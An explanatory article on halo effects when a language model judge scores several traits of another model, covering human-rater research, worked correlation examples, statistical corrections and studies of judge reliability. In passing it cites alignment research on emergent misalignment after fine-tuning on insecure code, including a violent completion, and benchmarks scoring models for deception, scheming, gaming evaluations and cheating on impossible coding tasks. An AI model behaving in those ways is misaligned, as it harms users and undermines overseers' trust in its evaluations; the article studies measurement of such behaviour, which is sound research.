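# Halo effects when one language model judge scores several traits of another model

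## What a model judge is and what a halo effect is

A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare the outputs of another model. Researchers use model judges because many properties of interest, such as honesty, have no answer key, and because it is slow for people to read every output. For example, an evaluation that runs 904 test scenarios on 24 models produces more than 21,000 conversations.

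A halo effect is a rating error that psychologists first described in human raters. A rater's overall impression of a person, or one striking property of that person, influences the rater's scores for unrelated properties. If model judges make the same error, their scores for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness will rise and fall together across models even when the traits themselves do not.

### From transcript to score

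A judge's input has three parts. The transcript is the text to assess, which can be anything from a single answer to a long conversation in which the model being judged also calls software tools. The rubric states what to look for and defines the scoring scale, and each separately scored item in it is a criterion. The rest of the prompt gives the judge its role and specifies the format of its reply. The judge returns a score, with or without written reasons.

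Published prompts vary a good deal. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives the judge a single criterion, asks for written feedback and then an integer from 0 to 4, and tells it to assess the answer "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". That instruction should reduce halo effects if the judge follows it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scoring prompt that asks the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return one integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. A halo effect can't be detected from this score because it records only the judge's overall impression, with no separate trait scores to compare.

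The other common automatic scorer is the reward model. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that a reward model learns its scoring function from preference data, so training fixes its criteria, and that it usually gives no reasons. A judge gets its criteria from the prompt, so anyone can use the same judge to score honesty and then flattery by changing the prompt. But its scores may also shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the randomness of text generation.

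Researchers can ask a judge to score one answer on a scale or to say which of two answers is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for both methods, one asking for a rating from 1 to 10 and the other for a choice between A, B and a tie. In a comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the result only shows how an answer ranks against the other one. Halo effects can occur with either method, since a judge asked to pick the more honest of two answers may pick the one that is better overall.

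A judge can score several criteria jointly or separately. Joint scoring gets all the scores from one call to the judge, while separate scoring uses one call per criterion and shows the judge only that criterion. The joint prompt in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) lists the criteria in order and requires exactly one line for each, with an integer from 1 to 5 and no explanation. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) uses separate scoring, with one prompt in which the judge decides only whether an answer is honest and another prompt for harmlessness. Joint scoring needs fewer calls, and the judge reads the transcript only once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still makes separate scoring its main procedure, following earlier work that recommends it as a guard against halo.

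Take an invented transcript. A user uploads a photograph of a list of expenses and asks a model whether the total of 412 is right. The model replies that the total is 421, that the user has swapped two digits, that it read the blurred last entry as a 9 and could be wrong about that, and that people who cannot add should not be in charge of money. Here are scores, equally invented, on a scale from 1 to 5:

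| Criterion | Separate scoring | Joint scoring, with a halo effect |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty | 5 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 |

Only courtesy deserves a low score. In the right-hand column, the insult has also lowered the scores for honesty and helpfulness, even though the model corrected the sum and volunteered that it was uncertain. A good judge would give the same three scores whether it scored the traits jointly or separately. But joint scoring adds a source of error. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so the judge has already written the 1 for courtesy when it gets to honesty, and that 1 can influence the honesty score. Separate scoring prevents this, but the insult can still affect every score because the judge reads it in the transcript each time.

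### The halo effect in human raters

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He studied army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and found that the ratings were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves could plausibly be. The manual *Procedures in employment psychology* reproduces his figures for one rater and 137 aviation cadets. Intelligence correlated at .58 with leadership, .51 with physique and .64 with character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

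Thorndike complained that such correlations were "too high and too even". They are too high because a cadet's physique is a poor guide to his intelligence. They are too even because intelligence should correlate much more strongly with leadership than with physique, but in these ratings the two correlations differ by only .07. He concluded that raters thought of a man as good or inferior in general and let that impression influence their ratings of each trait.

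That inference needs an estimate of how strongly the qualities are correlated in real cadets, which the ratings cannot supply. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, went further and argued that correlations between ratings cannot show that the effect exists at all, since people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. They wanted an experiment that held the attributes fixed and changed only the impression.

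An experiment on the halo effect used two filmed interviews, about seven minutes each, with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and enthusiastic and welcomed discussion. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan saw one version, rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from extremely appealing to extremely irritating. Mean liking on an 8-point scale was 5.48 for the warm interview and 3.18 for the cold one, and the other ratings differed in the same direction. Most viewers of the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most viewers of the cold one found them irritating. Viewers of the warm interview were about evenly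 divided on his accent, but an overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold interview disliked it.

To check whether the instructor had, for example, smiled more when playing warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. The silent films couldn't test his accent, so the accent result still depends on the assumption that he spoke the same way in both roles.

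The students seem not to have noticed the halo effect. When the experimenters asked some of them whether liking had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not. The experimenters asked other students the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold instructor believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which is roughly the opposite of what had happened. If something similar is true of model judges, the reasons a judge writes down are weak evidence of what produced its score.

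Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak and a strong form of the effect, a distinction that is useful for model judges too. In the weak form, the rater knows little about an attribute and fills the gap from the general impression. In the strong form, the rater has enough information to rate the attribute independently, but the general impression still changes the rating. The filmed instructor is an example of the strong form, and so is the invented expenses example, where the transcript contains clear evidence about honesty. But a judge may also have to score a trait that the transcript says almost nothing about, and it may then rely on its general impression, as in the weak form.

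Thorndike used "halo" for both the positive and the negative case. Later writers often call the negative case the horn effect. In it, a single bad property lowers the ratings of everything else, as the insult did. The horn effect is probably the bigger concern for research on AI alignment, which studies whether models behave as people intend, because the transcripts that matter most there are those in which a model does something alarming.

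None of this proves that language models rate the way people do, but there is some reason to expect it, because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases in management decisions and found each bias in at least some of the models. However, those models are now old, and choosing a budget is a different task from scoring a transcript.

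### Why two scores correlate

A judge's scores for honesty and harmlessness might correlate at .6 across a set of models. This correlation could have three causes, and only one of them is an error by the judge.

The traits may really be correlated in the model being judged. Training that makes a model more careful could make it both more truthful and less willing to help with a crime, and a judge whose scores showed no correlation between the two would then be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides decent evidence that this happens. In that study, health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of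 cheating on impossible coding tasks. Those evaluations differ in format and grading method, so a halo effect in one judge is a poor explanation for the improvement, although graders built on similar models could share a bias. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the raw correlations among a judge's scores for different traits ran from .48 to .79 depending on the judge, and it attributes raw values of this kind mostly to real correlation among writing abilities.

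Two scores can also correlate because their definitions overlap. The overlap is clearly built into the measures in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), where nine of the fifteen pairs among six measures of reasoning correlate strongly. The study attributes this to four of the measures sharing the same standardized input. Alignment rubrics can instead overlap in their wording. If one rubric counts gaming an evaluation as dishonest and another counts it as scheming, a single act lowers both scores, and a judge that applies both rubrics exactly as written will produce a correlation. Its ratings are correct, but the two scores contain less separate information than their names suggest.

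A rater's tastes can also make ratings of two traits correlate, even when neither rating has influenced the other. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes a hearty manner and admires brawn, and a drama major who likes wit and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability will correlate with that student's ratings of looks.

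Halo error occurs when a judge is given separate traits with separate definitions but fails to keep them apart when scoring. The correlation this adds between scores is spurious because it comes from the judging and would disappear if a perfect rater read the same transcripts. An impression that nudges every score in the same direction is enough to create it.

A recent alignment benchmark shows how hard the three are to separate in practice. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, some of them from Petri, a tool that automatically writes adversarial conversations. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37 behaviors on a shared scale from 1 to 5. Scores for different behaviors correlated at .54 on average. Petrova and Burden then used factor analysis, a method for identifying a few underlying variables that could explain many correlations,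 and found that a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variance. They interpret it as a general alignment factor, comparable to general intelligence in people.

They may be right. But the definitions overlap, because their honesty category includes not gaming evaluations and their scheming category includes staying aligned under evaluation. A halo effect is also possible, though not quite in the form of the expenses example. Each scenario tests one behavior, so a low score for one trait is unlikely to affect the score for another within a transcript. The halo would have to come from something consistent across a model's conversations, such as a polished and cautious manner that the judge likes everywhere.

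Petrova and Burden compared the judge with people on 50 scenarios. Its scores correlated at .84 with the average human score, which is good agreement about verdicts, but it agreed less with people about the reasons for them. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the judge and the human majority reached .69 when they marked which desired behaviors a transcript showed, and only .11 for problematic behaviors. People may also like a polished manner as much as the judge does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a judge is a measuring instrument and can be reliable without being valid. Across five public sets of labels, they found that scorers that read only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels.

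Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI compared many alignment evaluations, with varied formats and graders, across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation was .107, much lower than the .54, and the largest component accounted for 28.2% of the variance. The shared judge behind the .54 would help explain the difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because two other factors would also help explain it. The .54 comes from models by nine developers rather than one, and noise in the individual tests pulls correlations toward zero.

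### The problem for fine-tuned models

This ambiguity matters most in studies of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To study it, they compare variants of a model that differ only in their fine-tuning, often using one judge to score them all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses a single judge to score eight dimensions of alignment. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to score both malicious intent and the strength of particular character traits, with a separate prompt for each.

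*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* includes two completions of a sentence about a friend. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the variant fine-tuned on insecure code wrote of tracking the friend down with a gun. The second answer is plainly low in harmlessness. Its honesty is much harder to score, because it makes no factual claim and hides nothing; if anything, it is alarmingly frank. If a judge must still score honesty and gives a low number, it has probably based that number on the answer's violence.

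Suppose a researcher scores ten fine-tuned variants of the model, some of which write many violent answers and some few. Harmlessness scores fall as violent answers become more common. If the judge also marks down honesty whenever it reads something violent, honesty scores fall too. This would happen even if fine-tuning had changed only harmlessness, but the researcher would naturally conclude that it had damaged some disposition behind both traits. A developer who believed this might expect one repair to fix both, even though nothing was wrong with the model's honesty.

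A very high correlation between two scores does not show whether the traits really go together or the judge has a halo effect. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of .90 between harmful intentions and actual harmfulness across 15 models. The two may well be that closely related. But the sample mixes base models with misaligned and realigned ones, and almost any two measures that distinguish those groups will correlate strongly in it, with or without a halo. To separate the explanations, a researcher needs a case like the filmed instructor, in which one property changes and there is independent reason to think the other has stayed the same.

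## How a shared impression produces correlations between traits

A rater's scores for separate traits can become correlated in several ways. The rater may form a general impression that influences every score, let one salient trait influence the scores for the others, or be unable to tell the criteria apart. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared these three accounts on human ratings and found the general impression the most defensible. They suspected that the answer might vary with the rating context, so Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, examined whether changing the context could change the type of halo. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, reported further results consistent with the general impression account,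 which was still the prevailing one.

The three accounts make different predictions, which a researcher could check on a model judge.

### What each account predicts for a judge

If a judge works from a general impression, improving one trait of an answer should raise all the scores a little, including those for unrelated traits. The correlations between traits should also be fairly even, which was one of Thorndike's two complaints about the army ratings. *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020), a study of essays by second-language writers, notes that the halo effect may get worse when raters have to give an overall rating alongside the specific ones. A judge's rubric that begins with "overall quality" might do the same. So might an instruction to write a short assessment before scoring, since that assessment will often contain a general verdict.

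The salient-trait account predicts that the salient trait affects the scores for other traits, but not the reverse. In the invented expenses example, the insult lowered the honesty score. If courtesy is the salient trait, a lie would not have lowered the courtesy score. Which trait is salient can depend on the instructions. Kim's example is a writing scale that gives 30 points out of 100 to content and 5 to mechanics, which makes it obvious to raters that content matters more. A prompt that introduces the judge as a safety evaluator could make harmfulness salient in the same way. Violent answers would then get low honesty scores, while dishonest answers would keep their harmlessness scores.

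A judge that can't tell criteria apart should mix up only criteria that resemble each other. Kim describes raters who cannot separate word choice from grammar, so an essay's sophisticated vocabulary influences both scores. A judge might similarly confuse honesty with transparency and still score courtesy correctly. Clearer definitions should reduce this confusion. Scoring each criterion in a separate call may not help much, because the judge can read "honesty" as "transparency" in every call.

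Language models add the fourth route seen in the expenses example, where the scores a judge has already written in joint scoring can influence the next one. A model judge usually can't go back and change a score as a human rater can, although one that reasons before answering may settle all its scores before it writes any. If earlier scores influence later ones, whichever trait comes first will affect the others, so reversing the order of the criteria should reverse the direction of influence. The size of this effect is an empirical question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites three earlier studies that report halo-like effects in model judges.

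### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has many variants of a model. Their honesty, H, and their helpfulness, P, vary independently, each with variance 1. Both are measured from the average, so a variant with H = −1 is one standard deviation less honest than the average variant. A perfect judge would report H and P, so its two scores would have a correlation of 0.

Now suppose the judge's general impression of a variant is H + P, and that it adds half of this impression to each score:

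honesty score = H + ½(H + P) = 1.5H + 0.5P

helpfulness score = P + ½(H + P) = 0.5H + 1.5P

A variant with average honesty and helpfulness two standard deviations below average now gets an honesty score of −1. Across all the variants, the covariance of the two scores is (1.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1.5. Each score has a variance of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The two scores therefore have a spurious correlation of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

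If a judge adds some other fraction *a* of the impression, the correlation is *c* / (1 + *c*), where *c* = 2*a*(1 + *a*). The correlation is 0.8 if the judge adds the whole impression, 0.385 if it adds a quarter, and still 0.18 if it adds only a tenth.

Real scores also contain noise. If each score has independent noise of variance 0.5, the covariance stays at 1.5 but the variances rise to 3, so the correlation falls to 0.5. Researchers usually reduce noise by averaging over many transcripts. With ten transcripts per variant, the noise variance falls to 0.05 and the correlation rises to 0.588. With a hundred, the correlation is 0.599. More data therefore narrows the confidence interval around an estimate that approaches 0.6, even though the true correlation is 0.

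Calling the judge repeatedly on the same transcript has the same limitation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of twelve judges reached a dependability of .80 (where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores) with a single call. But on three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge differed more from the human scores than two trained people differed from each other.

For some purposes a halo effect does no harm. The sum of the two scores in the example is 2H + 2P, which ranks the variants exactly as H + P does. With noise included, the halo even improves this ranking, because it doubles the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, raising the signal's share of the variance in the sum from 2/3 to 8/9. Psychologists call a version of this the halo-accuracy paradox, and Kim cites a meta-analysis that found only a weak relationship between the size of halo effects and the accuracy of ratings.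 A researcher who only wants to know which variant is best overall can probably tolerate a halo effect, but one who wants to know whether fine-tuning damaged honesty can't.

The general impression is only one way to get 0.6. Each row of this table gives the same correlation between independent traits:

| Account | Honesty score | Helpfulness score | If only P rises by 1, honesty score rises by | If only H rises by 1, helpfulness score rises by |
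|---|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | 1.5H + 0.5P | 0.5H + 1.5P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness is salient | H + 0.75P | P | 0.75 | 0 |
| Criteria partly confused | 0.75H + 0.25P | 0.25H + 0.75P | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness scored first and kept in view | H + 0.75P | P | 0.75 | 0 |

The correlation alone does not show which account is right. If a salient trait is responsible, an experiment that changes one trait at a time would show that changing the salient trait shifts the other trait's score, but not the reverse. Reversing the order of the criteria would then show whether the trait was salient in itself or simply came first. A general impression and a confusion of criteria are harder to tell apart, since the scores in one row are exactly twice those in the other. Separating them requires another trait that resembles neither honesty nor helpfulness. A general impression would affect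 its score too, but confusion between honesty and helpfulness would not.

### Why the correlations cannot separate true from spurious

The example assumed a true correlation of 0, but a real study doesn't know the true correlation. Call it *r*, and let *k* be the correlation that the halo effect would produce between independent traits. When the judge adds the same fraction of H + P to both scores, the observed correlation is

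(*r* + *k*) / (1 + *rk*)

A researcher can't determine both the true correlation between traits and the size of the halo effect from the observed correlation alone. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 could occur if the traits are independent and the judge adds half of its impression to each score, if the true correlation is 0.28 and the judge adds a quarter, or if the true correlation is 0.6 and there is no halo effect.

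Scoring more traits does not separate the halo from the true correlations between traits. A judge that scores eight traits produces 28 observed correlations, but the 28 true correlations are unknown, and so is the strength of the halo, which adds at least one more unknown. Adding variants or transcripts only measures the 28 observed correlations more precisely. Separating the two requires something from outside the scores, such as an experiment, an independent measure of one trait, or an assumption about how the traits are related.

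Human experiments suggest that the correlation between ratings of different traits can be a poor guide to the true correlation between those traits. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotaped performances in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. The true correlations had only a small effect on the correlations between the ratings, which differed reliably only when the true correlations were extremely different. People overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. Solomonson and Lance, however, found no relationship between the size of the true correlations and the size of the halo error.

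The formula suggests how these two seemingly inconsistent results could both be right. If the halo effect has a constant strength of *k* = 0.6, true correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 produce observed correlations of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95. The inflation shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 because a correlation cannot exceed 1, so a halo effect is most misleading when the traits are actually unrelated.

Because of this confounding, *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. Ranking model judges by how weakly their trait scores correlate would have the same problem, since a low correlation could mean either that a judge distinguishes the traits well or that its scores are noisy.

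### Subtracting an overall score

One disputed way to correct for halo is to ask the judge for an overall score as well, then remove from each trait score whatever the overall score can predict. Statisticians call this partialling out. Frank Landy and colleagues proposed it for ratings of employees in 1980. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) argued that the method implies that specific qualities should be unrelated to overall performance, so that any correlation between them must be the rater's error, and that it would therefore also remove some of the true variance. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell replied to this and two other critiques in *Statistical control of halo* (1982), but *Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeated the objection.

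Partialling out a judge's overall score can remove a real correlation between traits. Suppose that some variants of a model are more careful than others, and that carefulness makes them both more honest and less harmful. Carefulness accounts for 0.6 of the variance in each trait, and the remaining 0.4 is independent between the two, so the true correlation between honesty and harmlessness is 0.6. A perfect judge reports both traits correctly and gives an overall score that tracks carefulness. Partialling out that score removes carefulness from both traits and leaves a correlation of 0. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the judge had a halo effect and that the traits were unrelated.

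The problem is worse if the overall score being removed is simply the average of the trait scores. With two traits of equal variance, such as honesty and harmlessness, removing the average leaves half the difference between the two scores for honesty and the same quantity with the opposite sign for harmlessness. The remaining correlation is therefore −1, whether the judge is perfect or has a strong halo effect. With eight equally correlated traits it is −1/7, again regardless of the judge. Removing the first factor from a factor analysis carries a similar risk, because that factor contains both what the traits really share and what the judge added.

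*Control of Halo Error* suggests using the overall score as a suppressor variable in a multiple regression instead. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling an unwanted part of another predictor. In the worked example, suppose the researcher has an independent measure of honesty for some of the variants, perhaps from tests with known answers. The researcher could then predict this measure from the judge's honesty score and its overall impression, H + P. The regression would give the honesty score a weight of 1 and the impression a weight of −0.5, which recovers H exactly. If the judge had no halo effect, the weight on the impression would be 0. This method works because the independent measure provides information that the correlations lack, but many of the traits that researchers ask judges to score have no such measure.

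### Impressions that every judge shares

Another approach is to give each trait to a different judge. How well this works depends on where the impression comes from. Some impressions come from a preference peculiar to one judge, such as a liking for bulleted lists. Others come from features of the transcript that almost any reader would notice, such as a fluent and thorough answer or a threat at the end.

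The judge that adds half of H + P to each score may also have a bias toward some style unrelated to either trait. If it scores both traits, this bias adds the same term, with variance 0.5, to both scores. The covariance is then 2, each variance is 3, and the correlation is 0.67. If a second judge with the same impression of H + P but an unrelated style bias scores helpfulness instead, the covariance drops to 1.5 and the correlation to 0.5. The style biases no longer add to the covariance, but the shared impression still makes the scores correlate even though the traits are independent.

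Human raters have this problem too. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, found evidence of spurious correlation when one rater gave several scores to the same piece of student writing, and found at most two distinct factors in the scores for expository essays. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Lai and colleagues compared this with having each rater score a single trait. The single-trait ratings seemed less prone to halo, but Lai and colleagues warned that halo could still occur because the same features of a text may influence all the raters.

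Model judges may share more of their impressions than human raters do, since their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. There is good evidence that they share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, four judges from different companies scored the same assistant replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another at .66 and with the human labels at .31. One of the judges, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities without any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

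*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this kind of dependence and found an average correlation of .391 between the errors of its nine judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide the same information, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make errors independent.

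The errors these studies measured in judges' verdicts may come from a shared gap in knowledge rather than a shared impression. Such a gap can also produce a halo. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. A judge that makes this mistake will probably score the answer too high for accuracy and helpfulness, and perhaps for honesty. A second judge with the same false belief would make the same mistake, so dividing the traits between the two would do little to reduce the halo.

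### Statistical models of bias between criteria

Researchers who collect ratings from crowd workers have tried to estimate the impression and remove it with a statistical model. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) begins with an experiment on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. They rated one criterion per task in one condition and all five together, in random order, in the other.

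The average ratings hardly changed. But when a worker rated a text on all five criteria at once instead of in separate tasks, the variance among the five ratings fell from .538 to .338 for reviews and from .558 to .404 for profiles. A halo effect would produce this drop, and the presence of an overall criterion may have encouraged it, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Ratings also varied less from one text to another in the joint condition, partly because workers avoided extreme scores. The single-criterion tasks also ran on different days, so drift in a worker's standards could have spread those ratings further apart.

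Ito and Kashima then wrote down a model of how a rating arises. In the basic version, a worker's rating of a text on one criterion is

*t* + *q* + *b* + *c* + noise

Here *t* is the general quality of the text, *q* is how much better or worse the text is on this criterion, *b* is the worker's leniency, and *c* is the usual level of ratings on the criterion. In the extended version, an impression *μ* replaces *t* + *b*. Each worker has one impression of each text, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *t* + *b* and variance 1, which affects all five of their ratings of that text. The full model also gives a worker's five ratings of a text the same amount of noise, to reflect the narrower spread in the joint condition.

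The model infers the most plausible values of *t* and *q* from the ratings. On the reviews, with six workers per text, the full model raised the correlation score for its estimates of general quality from .359 to .687. The results for single criteria were less consistent. With five workers, the score rose from .102 to .350 for coherence but fell from .516 to .332 for writing style.

The statistical model can separate a worker's impression from the quality of the text, *t*, because several workers rate each text. If one worker's five ratings of a review are all high and the other workers' ratings are not, the model can attribute the difference to that worker's impression. If every worker forms the same favorable impression, the model attributes it to *t*. It therefore corrects for impressions peculiar to one worker but not for shared ones. Using a different judge for each trait has the same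 limitation. With only one judge, the model cannot separate the impression from the quality.

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, instead used a model that sorts raters into two classes. For a normal rater, the chance of giving a higher score depends on the writer's ability, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. For a halo rater, all criteria share one difficulty. The model can therefore identify a halo rater as someone who gives similar scores on criteria that other raters treat as unequally difficult. Eckes and Jin report that it classified more than 99% of raters correctly in simulations.

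Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of real ratings from a German language exam. They found no clear case of halo among 18 raters who used three criteria, and flagged three of the 12 raters who used nine. The model did not fit either set better than a simpler model without halo raters. They point out that each rater had scored few essays and that the criteria differed little in difficulty, both of which make halo raters hard to detect.

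They also argue that the statistical model overturns an older conclusion that true and spurious halo cannot be separated in most practical settings. That seems too optimistic for language model judges, because the separation depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The model assigns each writer a single ability that determines performance on every criterion. That may be reasonable for essays, but for variants of a language model it would mean assuming from the start that honesty and helpfulness are one trait. A judge whose general impression moved both scores up and down together could also look normal if it scored honesty a point higher than helpfulness on average. And if every judge failed to distinguish two criteria, they would appear equally difficult, and the statistical model would attribute the similar scores to the criteria rather than the judges.

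## Correlations among the scores judges give, and comparison with human raters

Much of the reported evidence on halo effects in model judges consists of correlations between scores, because these are the easiest evidence to collect. The correlations can't show by themselves how much the judge contributed to them. The reports also conflict. In one study, judges barely distinguished five criteria, while in another, two judges distinguished four criteria about as sharply as experts did. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies calculated their figures.

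### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

A set of measures has discriminant validity if measures of different things give distinguishable results. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and rates which is better, and by how much, on a five-step scale. Feuer and colleagues asked for six such ratings in one call, first on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. They used four judges, all now old models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

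The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, with the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness, but the rank correlations averaged over the four judges were still above .93 for most pairs of criteria. Completeness and conciseness should conflict at least some of the time, so this looks like a very strong halo effect.

However, Feuer and colleagues probably computed the correlations across models, not single answers. They don't say which, but they report that the pattern got stronger when they converted the scores to Elo ratings, a chess-style ranking that exists only for whole models. Their reliability formulas also treat the 500 questions as test items and the models as test-takers. The comparison behind the .93 covered eleven models besides the baseline, ranging from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Almost any criterion would put OPT-125m near the bottom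 and GPT-4 near the top, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations.

A rank correlation over eleven models can also be high even when most models change position. If five separate pairs of neighbors swap places between the correctness and style rankings, ten of the eleven models have different positions, but the correlation is still .95.

The rubric itself adds some correlation, so even a judge that applied its definitions exactly as written would not produce independent scores. According to the rubric, short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Its definition of correctness also includes following the user's instructions about style and formatting.

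Feuer and colleagues also calculate an index of "psychometric validity", which is the average of three statistics:

- Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the different questions rank the models on one criterion. With 500 questions it is almost bound to be high. If scores on any two questions correlate at only .02, alpha is (500 × .02) / (1 + 499 × .02), or .91.
- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis. It divides a criterion's loading on its own underlying factor by its largest loading on any other factor. Feuer and colleagues rescale it so that a ratio of 1.5, a conventional threshold, counts as .5.
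- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between questions scored on different criteria by the average correlation between questions scored on the same criterion. It is close to 1 if a model's style score on one question predicts its correctness on another question as well as its correctness score does. The index uses 1 minus this ratio.

If the models are the test-takers, all three statistics inherit the problem with the .93.

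### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

The other measure in the study, "schematic adherence", asks how well the judge's five criterion scores predict its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fit the equation

overall = *b*₀ + *b*₁(correctness) + *b*₂(completeness) + *b*₃(safety) + *b*₄(conciseness) + *b*₅(style) + error

and record the share of the variance in the overall verdict that it explains. They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, and keep whichever explains more. These are the shares left unexplained:

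| Judge | Overall verdict unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges depart from their own rubrics. That is probably true of DeepSeek-R1-32B, but some of the unexplained variance has other causes. The prompt asked the judge to consider how much each criterion should matter for each question. A judge that did this well would weight correctness heavily for a physics question and style heavily for a poem, so no single set of weights would fit its verdicts. The analysis also counted unreadable replies as ties, which added to the unexplained variance. Unreadable replies made up 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts, depending on the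 run, and a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety verdicts.

If one impression shapes all six verdicts, the first five should predict the last one well, so a large unexplained share is not a sign of a halo effect. The 90% unexplained share is therefore hard to reconcile with correlations above .93, unless one figure describes single answers and the other describes averages. Suppose a tenth of the variance in each of two scores comes from differences between models that both scores reflect, and the rest is independent noise. Over single answers, the two scores correlate at .10. Averaging over 500 questions cuts the noise variance from .9 to .0018 and raises the correlation to .98. A judge can therefore be close to random on each answer and still appear, in the averages, to treat all its criteria as one.

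After the scores were converted to Elo ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings, and 100% when their squares and products were added. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that Elo ratings hide the judges' uncertainty. That may well be true, but if the regression ran over eleven models, the near-perfect fit is weak evidence of it. The equation with squares and products has 20 terms, enough to fit any eleven numbers exactly, and even five columns of random numbers would explain half the variance on average.

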